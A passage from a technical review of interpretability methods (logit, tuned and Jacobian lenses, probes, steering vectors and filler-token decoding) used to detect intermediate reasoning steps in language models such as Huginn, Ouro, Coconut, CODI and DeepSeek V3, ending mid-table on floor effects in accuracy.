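A tuned lens corrects for both offsets and changed coordinates, and Belrose and colleagues found that it has a much lower bias than the logit lens. But it is trained to match the model's final output, so when a task requires an intermediate concept that the model doesn't write down, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead. According to both *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) and *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* raises this as a problem for finding hidden steps.

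Suppose the state at layer 20 represents Italy but not yet Rome, and that in the lens's training text the model then outputs "Rome" in six out of ten such cases. The lens can lower its loss by translating the direction for Italy as "Rome". On a new question, "Rome" then rises in rank at layer 20, and "Italy" may never appear. A model that worked in two steps would fail the ordering test and look as if it had recalled the answer directly.

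This matters less when following the model's predictions. In three of the four models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the tuned lens agreed with their state-copying test, but only on the form of the prediction, so the agreement does not show that the lens would have found a bridge entity.

Training affects the results of probes as well as lenses. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared failed solutions in which one step had made a correct answer practically unreachable with failed solutions that could have been rescued at any point. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer is correct gave the unrecoverable solution the higher score in 76 percent of random pairs. A probe trained on how often continuations of failed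 solutions succeed did so in only 40 percent. The probes also differed in other ways, including which steps they could use, so the training labels may not fully explain the gap. Still, a researcher with only one probe could have reached a different conclusion about the model depending on which one they had.

### What the Jacobian lens measures

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to find concepts that an ordinary model can use and report, including concepts it is not about to output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit and tuned lenses instead mainly estimate the next token.

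An example from Wang and Reid shows how large the difference can be. They asked Qwen3.6-27B to describe a big match without naming the sport. As the model wrote about the thud of a boot connecting with a sphere, the Jacobian lens at layer 42 gave "football" a probability of 0.54. From the same state, the logit lens returned mostly punctuation and fragments, all with probabilities close to zero. They picked this position because it was characteristic, so the example does not show how often the lenses disagree this much.

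The Jacobian lens replaces all the layers between a state and its target with one matrix, the average of many local slopes. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when this is a good approximation. Let $h$ be the earlier state and $y$ the later one. If $h$ follows a normal distribution and $y$ is a smooth function of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

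The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of $y$ from $h$. For example, suppose $h$ is a single number and $y = h^3$. If $h$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$, and the best line also has slope 3, though it leaves 40 percent of the variance in $y$ unexplained because the relation is curved. If $h$ can only be −1 or 1, then $y$ always equals $h$, so the best line has slope 1, but the average derivative is still 3.

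The lens can fail because the relation is curved or because the states are not normally distributed. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrank as the source layer got closer to the target. They also found that a few position pairs dominate the average. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the strongest influence made it better at finding correct intermediate concepts.

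The equation suggests that the Jacobian lens is more like a tuned lens than its description implies. Where the equation holds, the Jacobian lens is also a best linear predictor of the later state, so it too could skip ahead to later results. The lenses still differ because the derivative holds the states at other positions fixed, whereas a tuned lens can use any correlation with them. The original Jacobian lens also averages over later positions. Experiments are needed to determine whether the Jacobian lens is better at showing intermediate results.

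### Short windows and false accumulation in looped models

If a change to the state pushes the output one way on half of the prompts and the opposite way on the other half, the average slope is zero, even though the effect is strong every time. Wang and Reid found more of this cancellation the further a state was from the target. Looped models are particularly affected because they apply so many layers in one forward pass. Wang and Reid therefore fitted several lenses to each looped model, with a different target for each lens.

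For Huginn, each lens worked reliably only in the one or two recurrent steps before its target. They applied four lenses to the same run on the prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi:

| Target of the lens | Steps at which "Tokyo" has rank 1 |
|---|---|
| End of step 4 | 2–3 |
| End of step 8 | 7 |
| End of step 12 | 10–11 |
| End of the coda, after step 16 | 14–15 |

The answer, Tokyo, is present in Huginn by step 2 or 3 and stays decodable, provided the target is close enough. A researcher who used only the last of these lenses would wrongly conclude that Huginn needs 14 steps to reach that answer.

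Ouro has a different limit. A lens aimed at the end of the last loop returned punctuation throughout the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop found meaningful words from loop 2 onwards. To find out why, Wang and Reid took states that contained "Italy" in the riddle about the boot-shaped country, and used the fitted matrices to carry them to later states that also contained it:

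| Start and end | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity of the states | "Italy" still decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The matrix that crosses Ouro's loop boundary reproduces the later state better than Qwen's matrix does, but it loses Italy, the concept of interest. A lens's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it can find an intermediate result. Wang and Reid's explanation for the loss is that each loop ends by converting its state into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts it back in a way that no single linear map can reproduce. Ouro itself retains Italy, which can be decoded again in the middle of loop 3.

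Unequal distances between states and the target of their lens can also create a false trend. Wang and Reid at first decoded all of Huginn's depth with the four lenses in the Tokyo example. On a prompt about what the largest land animal eats, they counted how often the words they were tracking appeared among the top eight tokens. The count rose with depth, but later states happened to lie closer to the target of their lens than earlier ones did, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the model was gradually collecting relevant concepts.

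Fitting twelve more lenses put every state within one recurrent step of a target. The total count increased from 638 to 1,622, and the 32 layers that previously had counts of zero now had nonzero counts. The count also no longer rose through most of the loop. It was 21 in the first step, stayed between 86 and 108 through the middle steps, and jumped to 343 in the coda.

Even with evenly spaced targets, the count rises within each step as the states approach the target and then falls back. If the concept were equally present throughout, the lens would still produce a pattern that repeats with each step in a plot of every block.

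Wang and Reid point out that the Jacobian lens can also miss anything the model holds but is not currently using, because it measures influence on the target. No choice of target can remove this limitation. They asked the models to keep lists of words in mind and counted how many the lens could find. The average was 0.7 words in Qwen, 2.4 in Ouro and 1.8 in Huginn. Decomposing each state into a weighted sum of token directions, instead of ranking tokens, at least doubled these averages, to 2.0, 4.9 and 3.6. Since the models were the same, these numbers reflect the decoding method more than memory. In 2\*3+1, the 6 could likewise disappear from the readout after the addition because it no longer affects the output.

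### Training can make states readable

A state near the end of a model can be harder to decode than an earlier one. At the end of Ouro's third loop, the logit lens's top token matches the final output for 92 percent of Wikipedia tokens, because training made that state readable. The match rate is only 71 percent 47 layers later, one layer before the end of the fourth loop.

On the chat prompts, Huginn's figure stays between 15 and 25 percent throughout the loop. That is far below the 64 to 71 percent at Ouro's loop ends, but Qwen3.6-27B never exceeded 9 percent between layers 8 and 40. Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn's training had a similar effect to Ouro's, because varying the number of recurrent steps made the model produce an output from states at many depths. This explanation fits R4 better than R1, R2 or R3, because only R4's output ever went to the coda.

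The states that are easiest to decode may be the least likely to contain an intermediate result. For 2\*3+1, a state that ranked 6 above 7 at the end of one of Ouro's loops would have increased the training loss. We would expect a 6 to appear in the middle of a loop, where the logit lens works badly. The Jacobian lens found "Italy" in the middle layers.

### Steering without decoding

A decoder that finds nothing may have missed information the model can use. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for such cases with function vectors. A function vector is the average hidden state on prompts with solved examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. Steering means adding this vector to the hidden state at the last position of a new prompt, which can make the model perform the task without examples.

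Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on 6 models, for 72 task-model combinations. Steering counted as successful if the model was right more than 10 percent of the time. The logit lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token was in the top ten for more than 10 percent of the examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering succeeded but the logit lens did not.

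A simplified tuned lens, which could rescale and shift each number in the state but not mix them, made almost no difference. Nadaf then trained a small neural network to identify the answer, along with a control network that had to learn randomly shuffled answers from the same states. To count as a success, the real network had to beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. Three examples show how much the outcome varied:

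| Task and model | Logit lens | Neural network | Control network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter, Gemma-2-9B instruct | 8% | 91% | 35% |
| Capital, Llama-3.1-8B base | 6% | 40% | about 13% |
| Object colour, all six models | varies | 82–88% | 88–99% |

The neural network succeeded in 5 of the 10 combinations. In the other 5, steering was right 46 to 90 percent of the time, although all three decoders had found nothing.

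The first-letter result is the clearest evidence that the logit lens can give a false negative. At layer 38 of 42, the state contained enough information to identify the letter, but the logit lens recovered almost none of it. The network may have worked out some of the letters itself from the identity of the word, as the coda might finish a sum. But it was tested on words it had not seen in training, so it could not simply have memorized their first letters.

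The five combinations in which every decoder failed are weaker evidence than they appear, because the three that involve the colours of objects are almost uninformative. Common colours are so few that a network can reach about 88 percent by listing the ten most frequent ones, without using the state. The control scored 88 to 99 percent, which left the real network little or no room to beat it.

The decoders were also applied to the states before steering, when the model had no examples showing which task to perform. A function vector may supply that instruction, and later layers may then compute the answer. In that case, the state before steering did not contain an answer for a decoder to find. Nadaf similarly concludes that these vectors encode instructions rather than answers.

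Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to Llama's states after steering, and the right capital was in the top ten at most 7.8 percent of the time at any layer, yet steering reached 88 percent accuracy on this task. The two figures probably don't both concern the next token, since steering counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the very next one. If they did, they would be hard to reconcile, because the logit lens at the last layer is the model's own output.

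### What a null result shows

If one decoder does not detect an intermediate value, we can conclude only that it did not rank the value above its control in the states examined. To conclude that the model never computed the value, we also need evidence that the decoder would have detected it if the model had computed it.

Lu and colleagues used two decoders on their 67 sums, which is better than using one. But their choice of blocks already favoured the final answer, and a coda lens that can complete part of the sum favours it further. Their finding that the intermediate result did not appear first is therefore only weak evidence against hidden steps.

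Adding decoders helps most when they fail for different reasons. The logit lens and the tuned lens both use the same unembedding, so they can share its bias toward particular tokens. A classifier trained to predict the correct intermediate results would be a more independent check, as long as it is compared with a control trained on shuffled labels.

Using more lenses also raises the chance of a false positive. If four lenses each ranked a random digit first, at least one would rank the 6 first on 34 percent of questions. The control digit must therefore also count as a hit whenever any of the four lenses ranks it first.

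Comparisons across steps with the Jacobian lens should use states at the same distance from their targets. This takes little compute in Huginn because a lens fitted for one step can be reused for the others. When aligned by distance to the target, the fitted matrices for targets at steps 8 and 12 are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. The alignment has to be exact, since shifting one of the matrices by a single step lowers the similarity to 0.43.

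Wang and Reid set chance level at the halfway point of the vocabulary. That is too lenient for digits, but it can still show when a lens fails completely.

A positive control would make a null result much stronger. One could give Huginn problems such as 2\*3 on their own, in the same format, and keep only those it answers correctly. If the lens cannot find the 6 inside the loop for 2\*3, its failure to find a 6 in 2\*3+1 is uninformative. If it can, the null result is stronger evidence, although Huginn might store a number differently when it is about to write it than when it is about to add to it.

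## Recovering intermediate values at latent and filler positions

Lu and colleagues looked for hidden steps at a single position, just before Huginn wrote its answer. Several studies from 2026 instead use models with extra positions between the question and the answer. These positions contain no meaningful words, and the researchers search them for the values that a solution requires. The best of these studies also check how often values from other problems appear at the same positions.

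The extra positions remove one of the confounds in Huginn's results. Digits decoded just before an answer may appear only because the model is predicting a number as the next token. In a row of dots, the next token is usually another dot, so a 79 decoded there needs a different explanation.

### Coconut and CODI

When an ordinary model writes out its reasoning, it turns each final hidden state into a word, and the vector for that word becomes the next input. Coconut and CODI are training methods that produce models able to skip the word:

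$$\text{written: } x_{t+1} = E(w_t), \qquad \text{latent: } x_{t+1} = h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state at position $t$, $w_t$ is the word the model picks from it, and $E$ turns a word into an input vector. The vector the model feeds back is called a latent token. CODI first passes it through a small two-layer network. One special marker starts the latent stretch and another ends it, and the model then writes its answer. Later positions can attend to every latent token, so an intermediate result stored in one of them remains available.

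Coconut and CODI both rely on written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces those steps with latent tokens in stages until none are left. CODI trains one model to solve problems with written steps and with latent tokens at the same time. It also trains the hidden state just before the answer in latent mode to be closer to the hidden state at the same point after a written solution.

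In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied both methods on two small base models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent tokens per problem. They searched for intermediate values only in arithmetic word problems, because the models' answers to two sets of logic puzzles were almost the same without latent tokens. They applied the logit lens to the last layer, which is how the model normally chooses a word, so the choice of decoder matters less than it did for Huginn's inner blocks.

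### Searching backwards from the answer

One of the problems concerns Carmen, who takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question asks how long she spent. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered correctly, and the top ten tokens at its latent positions included these numbers:

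| Decoded state | Relevant numbers in the top ten |
|---|---|
| First | 3, 10 |
| Second | 30 |
| Fourth | 5, 8 |
| Fifth | 40 |
| Sixth | 30 |
| Seventh | 70 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a backtracking search to check for such traces automatically. It starts from the last step and requires the correct answer, 70, to be among the top ten tokens where the model writes its answer. It then looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and for the numbers that produce them at positions before those. The search ignores plus and multiplication signs, which rarely appeared among the decoded tokens. A trace counts as found only if every number is present and comes before the result that depends on it.

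For correctly answered problems, the rate depends on what the search accepts:

| What the search accepts | Coconut on GPT-2 Small | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original solution | 54% | – |
| Any known valid solution | 65% | 8–17% |
| Any known valid solution, with operands taken from the question | 93% | 65–71% |

The first allowance helps because most problems have several valid solutions (between one and ten known solutions, with a median of five). A model that adds the same numbers in a different order fails the first test but may pass the second. Having several solutions also makes the search more likely to succeed by accident.

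The second allowance makes a bigger difference. With it, the search has to find only two of the seven numbers in Carmen's problem, 30 and 40. The 10, 3, 5 and 8 count as present because they are in the question, and 70 counts because the model gave that answer. The allowance is reasonable, since a model can attend to the numbers in the question without copying them into latent tokens. The other three models mostly stored intermediate results without the operands, so their rates rose the most.

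But the allowance also makes the test much easier. A two-step problem requires only one decoded value. A one-step problem requires none and passes automatically if the model answers correctly and both operands are in the question. The 93 percent therefore mainly shows that the lens can usually find the few intermediate results in most problems, not that Coconut stores whole solutions in its latent tokens.

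As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe randomly chose five traces from other problems with the same number of steps. At least one of the five could be found only 2 to 8 percent of the time, even when operands could come from the question. With five traces, the control had about as many chances to match as the valid solutions did, so its low rate shows that the top-ten lists don't contain so many numbers that any calculation could be found in them.

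Still, the control is not fully matched. A trace from another problem usually ends in a different answer, so it presumably often fails at the first step of the search. Its operands are also unlikely to appear in the question. Whenever the model answers correctly, the correct trace ends in the model's answer and uses operands from the question. A stricter control would combine the question's own numbers wrongly, as in 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15, and check how often 80 and 15 appear where 30 and 40 should.

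With operands from the question allowed, the search found a correct trace for 24 to 36 percent of the models' wrong answers, compared with 65 to 93 percent of their right answers. The search first requires the correct answer to be in the top ten, which was true for only 46.5 to 56 percent of the wrong answers. Among those, the success rate must have been between 43 and 77 percent. Much of the difference between right and wrong answers therefore comes from this first requirement and not from missing intermediate results.

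A correct trace can be present without the model following it, as one of the wrong answers shows. The problem is to find how much money Bailey had at the start if she receives \$5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with \$100. Coconut answered 140, apparently by adding 40 to 100 instead of subtracting. The search still found the whole correct trace, since 40 was the top token at the second latent position and the correct answer, 60, was in the top ten at the end, though ranked below 140.

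The search can also miss a valid calculation. In a problem about how many crabs three people own, the listed solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. Coconut's decoded values contained 36 and 46 but no 76, which suggests that it added all three numbers at once. None of the known solutions did this, so the search failed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from such cases that their rates underestimate how much of the models' reasoning can be decoded.

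### Searching forwards with changed prompts

The backtracking search needs a known solution, so it cannot recover what a model did when the model solved the problem in an unexpected way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also devised forward chaining, a search that builds a trace from the decoded numbers and tests each step by changing the question.

For example, Ali has won 22 medals, and Izzy has won 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the question asks for that total. At the third latent token of CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, the highest-ranked whole number was 17. The search takes this as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it, using numbers from the question, earlier results and other decoded numbers. It found two candidates, 5 + 22 − 10 and 22 − 5. It then made three changed versions of the question for each candidate and checked whether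 the decoded number changed as that candidate predicts:

| Candidate | Change to the question | Predicted number | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 22 − 10 | 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 + 22 − 10 | 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 |
| 5 + 22 − 10 | 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 |
| 22 − 5 | 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 |
| 22 − 5 | 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 22 − 5 | 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 |

The results clearly support 22 − 5. The same procedure identified 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth latent token and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. Finally, the search works back from the answer and keeps the steps that lead to it. The trace counts as verified only if every step passes.

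Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this on 460 problems whose numbers are all different and each fit into one token. For the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered correctly, the share with a verified trace depended on how many of the three changes had to succeed at each step:

| Required successes per step | Problems with a verified trace |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 67% |

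The first threshold is too loose, because the wrong candidate 5 + 22 − 10 passes it in Ali's problem. The last threshold can be too strict. In the same problem, the final step, 39 × 10, passed only two of its three checks, perhaps because the model miscalculated the answer to one of the changed questions. The strictest rule therefore rejects a trace that matches the written solution. Perhaps 84 percent is the most sensible estimate, and even 67 percent is high for a test that doesn't use the solution.

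Changing the question is also a better control than the random traces. If the lens decoded 17 only because the model is biased toward that number in medal problems, 17 would have stayed the top-ranked value when Ali's 22 became 23. If a step passes this test, its decoded value depends on the question's numbers as the calculation requires, but the model may still not use that value to reach its answer.

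The results for the other models were weaker. Verified traces were up to 49 percentage points less common for Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B than for Coconut on GPT-2 Small, though the size of the base model made little difference for CODI. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the rate was up to 62 points lower when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in those cases and so makes more mistakes. But a model that fails on the original question will probably also miscalculate some of the changed ones, which alone would lower the rate.

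### Fewer values survive in longer chains

In Ali's problem, CODI stored 17 in its third latent token and 39 in its fifth. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, earlier work on CODI found that these two tokens hold the first two intermediate results in three-step word problems generally, and used patching to confirm that the model needs them. Forward chaining depends on this regularity because the new value from a changed question has to appear at the same position as the original value.

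The arrangement varies across CODI models. In a problem about the price of yogurt, CODI on GPT-2 Small had the first intermediate result, 60, at its first latent token and the second, 15, at its third latent token.

Longer solutions are harder to recover. When the model answered correctly, the backtracking search succeeded on 99 percent of two-step problems and 38 percent of five-step problems for Coconut on GPT-2 Small, and on 85 and 20 percent for CODI. Some decline is inevitable, because a five-step solution has four intermediate results and a two-step solution has only one. If CODI stored each of the four as reliably as it stores the one in a two-step problem, the search would find them all 52 percent of the time (0.85⁴). The rest of the drop suggests that the models skip steps in long solutions. Coconut on GPT-2 Small may also run out of latent tokens, since it has only six and learned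 to replace each written step with two.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this with chains of controlled length. They trained a three-layer CODI model on a task in which each step multiplies the running value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which reduces to 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The model has to output 21, and the intermediate result is 5. A chain with two such steps is a two-hop problem.

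On two-hop problems, the logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the six latent tokens. If all inputs are equally likely, a lens that always picked the same number would average less than 0.08, because even the most common intermediate result occurs in fewer than 8 percent of problems. On three-hop problems, both intermediate results appeared. On problems with four or more hops, only the last one or two did, including in chains of 31 hops. Trained classifiers also failed to find the earlier results, so their absence is probably not due to a limitation of the logit lens.

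Liang and Pan varied the number of latent tokens from 1 to 20 on the 31-hop chains, and the model still showed only the last intermediate results. This makes a shortage of latent tokens less likely as a general explanation for the missing earlier results, at least for CODI.

Liang and Pan argue that the model can leave out the early values because the task discards most of the information in them. For example, if the next input is 10, running values of 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, so it no longer matters which was correct. In general, if the input $x$ and 50 have the greatest common divisor $d$, the step maps $d$ different values to each result. Of the 49 nonzero inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, so most steps lose some information. The answer to a long chain therefore depends mainly on the last few inputs and a rough summary of what came before.

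Such a summary would be hard to decode. If all that matters is whether the running value is one of 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 48, the model could store just that fact, which no number token expresses. A lens or classifier used to recover the exact value would then detect little, even though the model would still be tracking the chain.

To test their explanation, they changed the divisor. With a prime such as 41, every nonzero input keeps different values distinct, so the model can't discard the early ones. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result could no longer be recovered from the latent tokens. Composite divisors from 42 to 50 largely preserved the original pattern. Liang and Pan saw the same contrast in a task without modular arithmetic, where they could choose directly how many steps lose information.

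There may be no intermediate results to decode in the prime case, and perhaps also in the many sums that Huginn got wrong. The long chains with a divisor of 50 show that intermediate results can also be missing when the model can compress its work on a task.

### Readable because of written solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that Coconut and CODI may be easy to decode because both methods learn from written solutions, which could lead the models to store the same numbers a person would write down. They warn that the logit lens may fail on models that learn to reason in hidden states during pretraining, such as Huginn.

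An experiment by Liang and Pan supports this concern. They removed parts of CODI's training objective to see which ones make the latent tokens readable. When they stopped training the latent mode's state to match the state from the written solution, the last intermediate results still appeared. When they also stopped training the model to write solutions, those results disappeared. Learning to write the steps seems to make the latent tokens readable, even though the model never writes any steps in latent mode. This conclusion assumes the model could still solve the task without that training.

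So we can't infer from a successful search in Coconut or CODI whether to expect a 6 inside Huginn. Models whose extra positions had no such training are more useful for that.

### Two facts and a sum over a row of dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models without latent tokens, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Adding filler tokens between the question and the answer, mostly dots or a counting sequence such as "1 2 3 4 5", made the models somewhat more accurate. The filler is the same for every question, so any question-specific information at the filler positions must be in the hidden states.

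One task asks for the sum of two facts, as in "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to retrieve 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, looked only at number tokens, and counted how often the top one was exactly the value they wanted. For 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, these were the best places to find each value:

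| Value | Position | Layer | Top number is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | the label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact | one of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | where the answer begins | 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact appears early in the filler, the second later, and the sum only in the last layers just before the answer. The Jacobian lens gave the same three locations and rates within 2 points of these, so the choice of lens mattered far less than in Huginn.

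Without filler, the lens decoded the sum at the answer position but the two facts only weakly, even when DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. This weakens Lu and colleagues' null result, since a model can evidently retrieve and combine two values that are only weakly decodable at the last position.

When DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 gave a wrong answer, the two facts were usually still present, but the sum was not. Brauer and colleagues used ten dots as filler and pooled the numbers decoded across them. The correct sum was among DeepSeek V3's top two numbers for 21.7 percent of right answers and 2.0 percent of wrong ones, and among Kimi K2's for 11.2 and 0.7 percent. Both facts were in the top two more often when the answer was wrong, probably because the sum took one of those places less often.

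Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve the facts but then fail to combine them. The evidence for retrieval is convincing, but the correct sum would also be missing if a model combined the facts incorrectly, for example by adding 74 and 6 and getting 82. One could distinguish these two failures by checking whether the wrong answer appears at the filler positions before the model writes it.

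### Decoding without known values

All of this requires knowing which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that starts from the hidden states alone:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. At each layer and position, subtract every token's average probability over all the questions.
3. Add up what remains for each token and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
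4. Optionally, give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask which values the first model was working with.

The score of token $v$ for question $q$ is therefore approximately

$$\text{score}_q(v) = \sum_{\ell,\,t}\Big(p_{q,\ell,t}(v) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q'} p_{q',\ell,t}(v)\Big)$$

where $p_{q,\ell,t}(v)$ is the probability that the lens gives to $v$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $N$ is the number of questions.

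Suppose the word "filler" has a probability of 0.40 at some position for every question. Subtracting the average across questions leaves 0. If 74 has a probability of 0.30 for the tungsten question but only 0.01 on average, 0.29 remains. The subtraction therefore removes token preferences shared by all questions, much as a matched control does, but it can also remove useful information. When the filler was a counting sequence, the subtraction suppressed numbers that were also intermediate values, and one judge's top-ten success rate fell from 90.6 to 79.1 percent. When the filler was ten dots, the subtraction raised another judge's top-two success rate from 73.8 to 82.4 percent.

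The next table shows how often the correct value was among the top two decoded tokens and how often it was among the top two guesses of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the two-fact sums, both facts had to be in the top two. In the letter task, a question might ask for the last letter of an Indian state's capital, so the hidden value is the city's name. All figures are for questions the model answered correctly.

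| Task and model | Top two tokens | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact sum, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact sum, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

To check whether the judge could have guessed the values from the type of task, Brauer and colleagues gave it the list from a different question with the same kind of filler. With ten dots as filler, it named the right value for DeepSeek V3's one-fact sums only about 1 percent of the time, and never named both values for the two-fact sums. The lists therefore contain information about the particular question.

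That leaves open whether the judge reads the values off the list or works them out. One printed list for a two-fact sum has the Chinese word for boron in first place, "Neptune" in second, 93 in fourth and 5 in sixth. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and neptunium element 93 could name both numbers without seeing either. Brauer and colleagues tested this on the two-fact sums by altering the lists:

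| What the judge received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Full list, with both facts replaced by random numbers | 39.2% | 28.2% |

Given only numbers, the judge did no better than taking the top two, and it did much worse when the correct numbers were missing. Brauer and colleagues infer that the judge selects numbers from the list rather than generating them.

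That is true of many cases but not all. For DeepSeek V3, the judge still named both facts 39.2 percent of the time when neither was in the list, slightly more often than with the numbers alone. The judge must have worked them out from the element names, which may appear in the filler only because the model copied them from the question. When the judge retrieves the atomic numbers itself, its success is not evidence that DeepSeek V3 had done so. The 35.2 percent measured without a judge is a safer figure for this model, though probably too low, since the second fact often ranked just outside the top two.

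The systems of equations avoid this problem. They use made-up variable names and random numbers, so the judge has no outside knowledge to draw on and adds almost nothing. In one example, the prompt gives bec = 50, defines cad as 2 × bec − 21 and asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to go through 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129. Brauer and colleagues scored 79, the value of cad.

This middle value was among DeepSeek V3's top five numbers for 94.8 percent of the questions, compared with 1.3 percent when the list came from another question. Copying can't explain the result, because the starting value, which is in the prompt, was in the top five only 21.9 percent of the time. When the middle value wasn't ranked first, the top number was usually the next one in the chain, such as 158. This is the strongest evidence of intermediate computation among the decoding results for models without latent training.

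Brauer and colleagues also compared where these values appear in DeepSeek V3 with 25 dots, with no filler, and with written reasoning. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With dots, they appeared in the same order across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They caution that the comparison rests on averaged plots for a single task. Even so, the no-filler result is close to what Lu and colleagues hoped to find in Huginn, although DeepSeek V3 applies each of its layers only once.

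## Whether more depth or more hidden steps improve accuracy

Researchers can also test for hidden computation behaviourally, without using a lens to decode anything. If recurrent steps, latent tokens or filler tokens help a model answer questions, its accuracy should rise and fall with their number. This test has its own confound, since a model may do badly with fewer steps simply because it rarely or never trained that way.

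In one failed training run of Huginn, Geiping and colleagues found that the model predicted unseen text equally well with 1 recurrent step and with 32, because it had learned not to use the state from the previous step. They changed the layer design and lowered the learning rate, and in the final run more steps improved the predictions.

### Huginn on grade-school word problems

Lu and colleagues tested Huginn on GSM8K with 4 to 256 recurrent steps. They again asked for the final answer only, and each of the eight solved examples in the prompt gave just a number. The right-hand column converts their percentages into problems, out of the 1,319 in the test set:

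| Recurrent steps | Accuracy without written steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11% | 41 |
| 8 | 4.47% | 59 |
| 16 | 4.78% | 63 |
| 32 | 4.93% | 65 |
| 64 | 4.70% | 62 |
| 128 | 4.93% | 65 |
| 256 | 4.62% | 61 |

Huginn solved 24 more problems with 32 steps than with 4. This is probably a real improvement, because a gap this large would arise by chance less than 3 percent of the time, even if Huginn solved entirely different problems at the two depths. From 8 steps onwards, the results differ by at most 6 problems, which could easily be due to chance.

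Lu and colleagues report that, with written steps, accuracy at 64 recurrent steps is 24.87 percent under strict scoring, which requires a particular answer format, and 38.13 percent under flexible scoring, which is more lenient about where the number appears. Geiping and colleagues report the same two figures for 32 steps without chain-of-thought prompting, and higher scores with it (34.80 and 42.08 percent). By either set of figures, writing out the steps raises accuracy by at least 20 points, compared with less than 2 for extra depth.

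The flat part of the curve is weak evidence against hidden steps, because Huginn's states mostly settle and extra steps then add nothing. Huginn's training also did little to encourage long chains of hidden steps. It used an average of 32 recurrent steps but passed the training signal back through only the last eight, so it never directly trained an early step to produce something that the model would use twenty steps later.

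The low scores raise a different problem, called a floor effect. When a task is too hard, a real improvement in computation can leave accuracy close to zero. Suppose that a model gets each operation right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that a problem needs $n$ operations. It then solves the problem with probability $p^n$:

| Chance of getting one operation right | One operation | Two operations | Four operations |
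|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |

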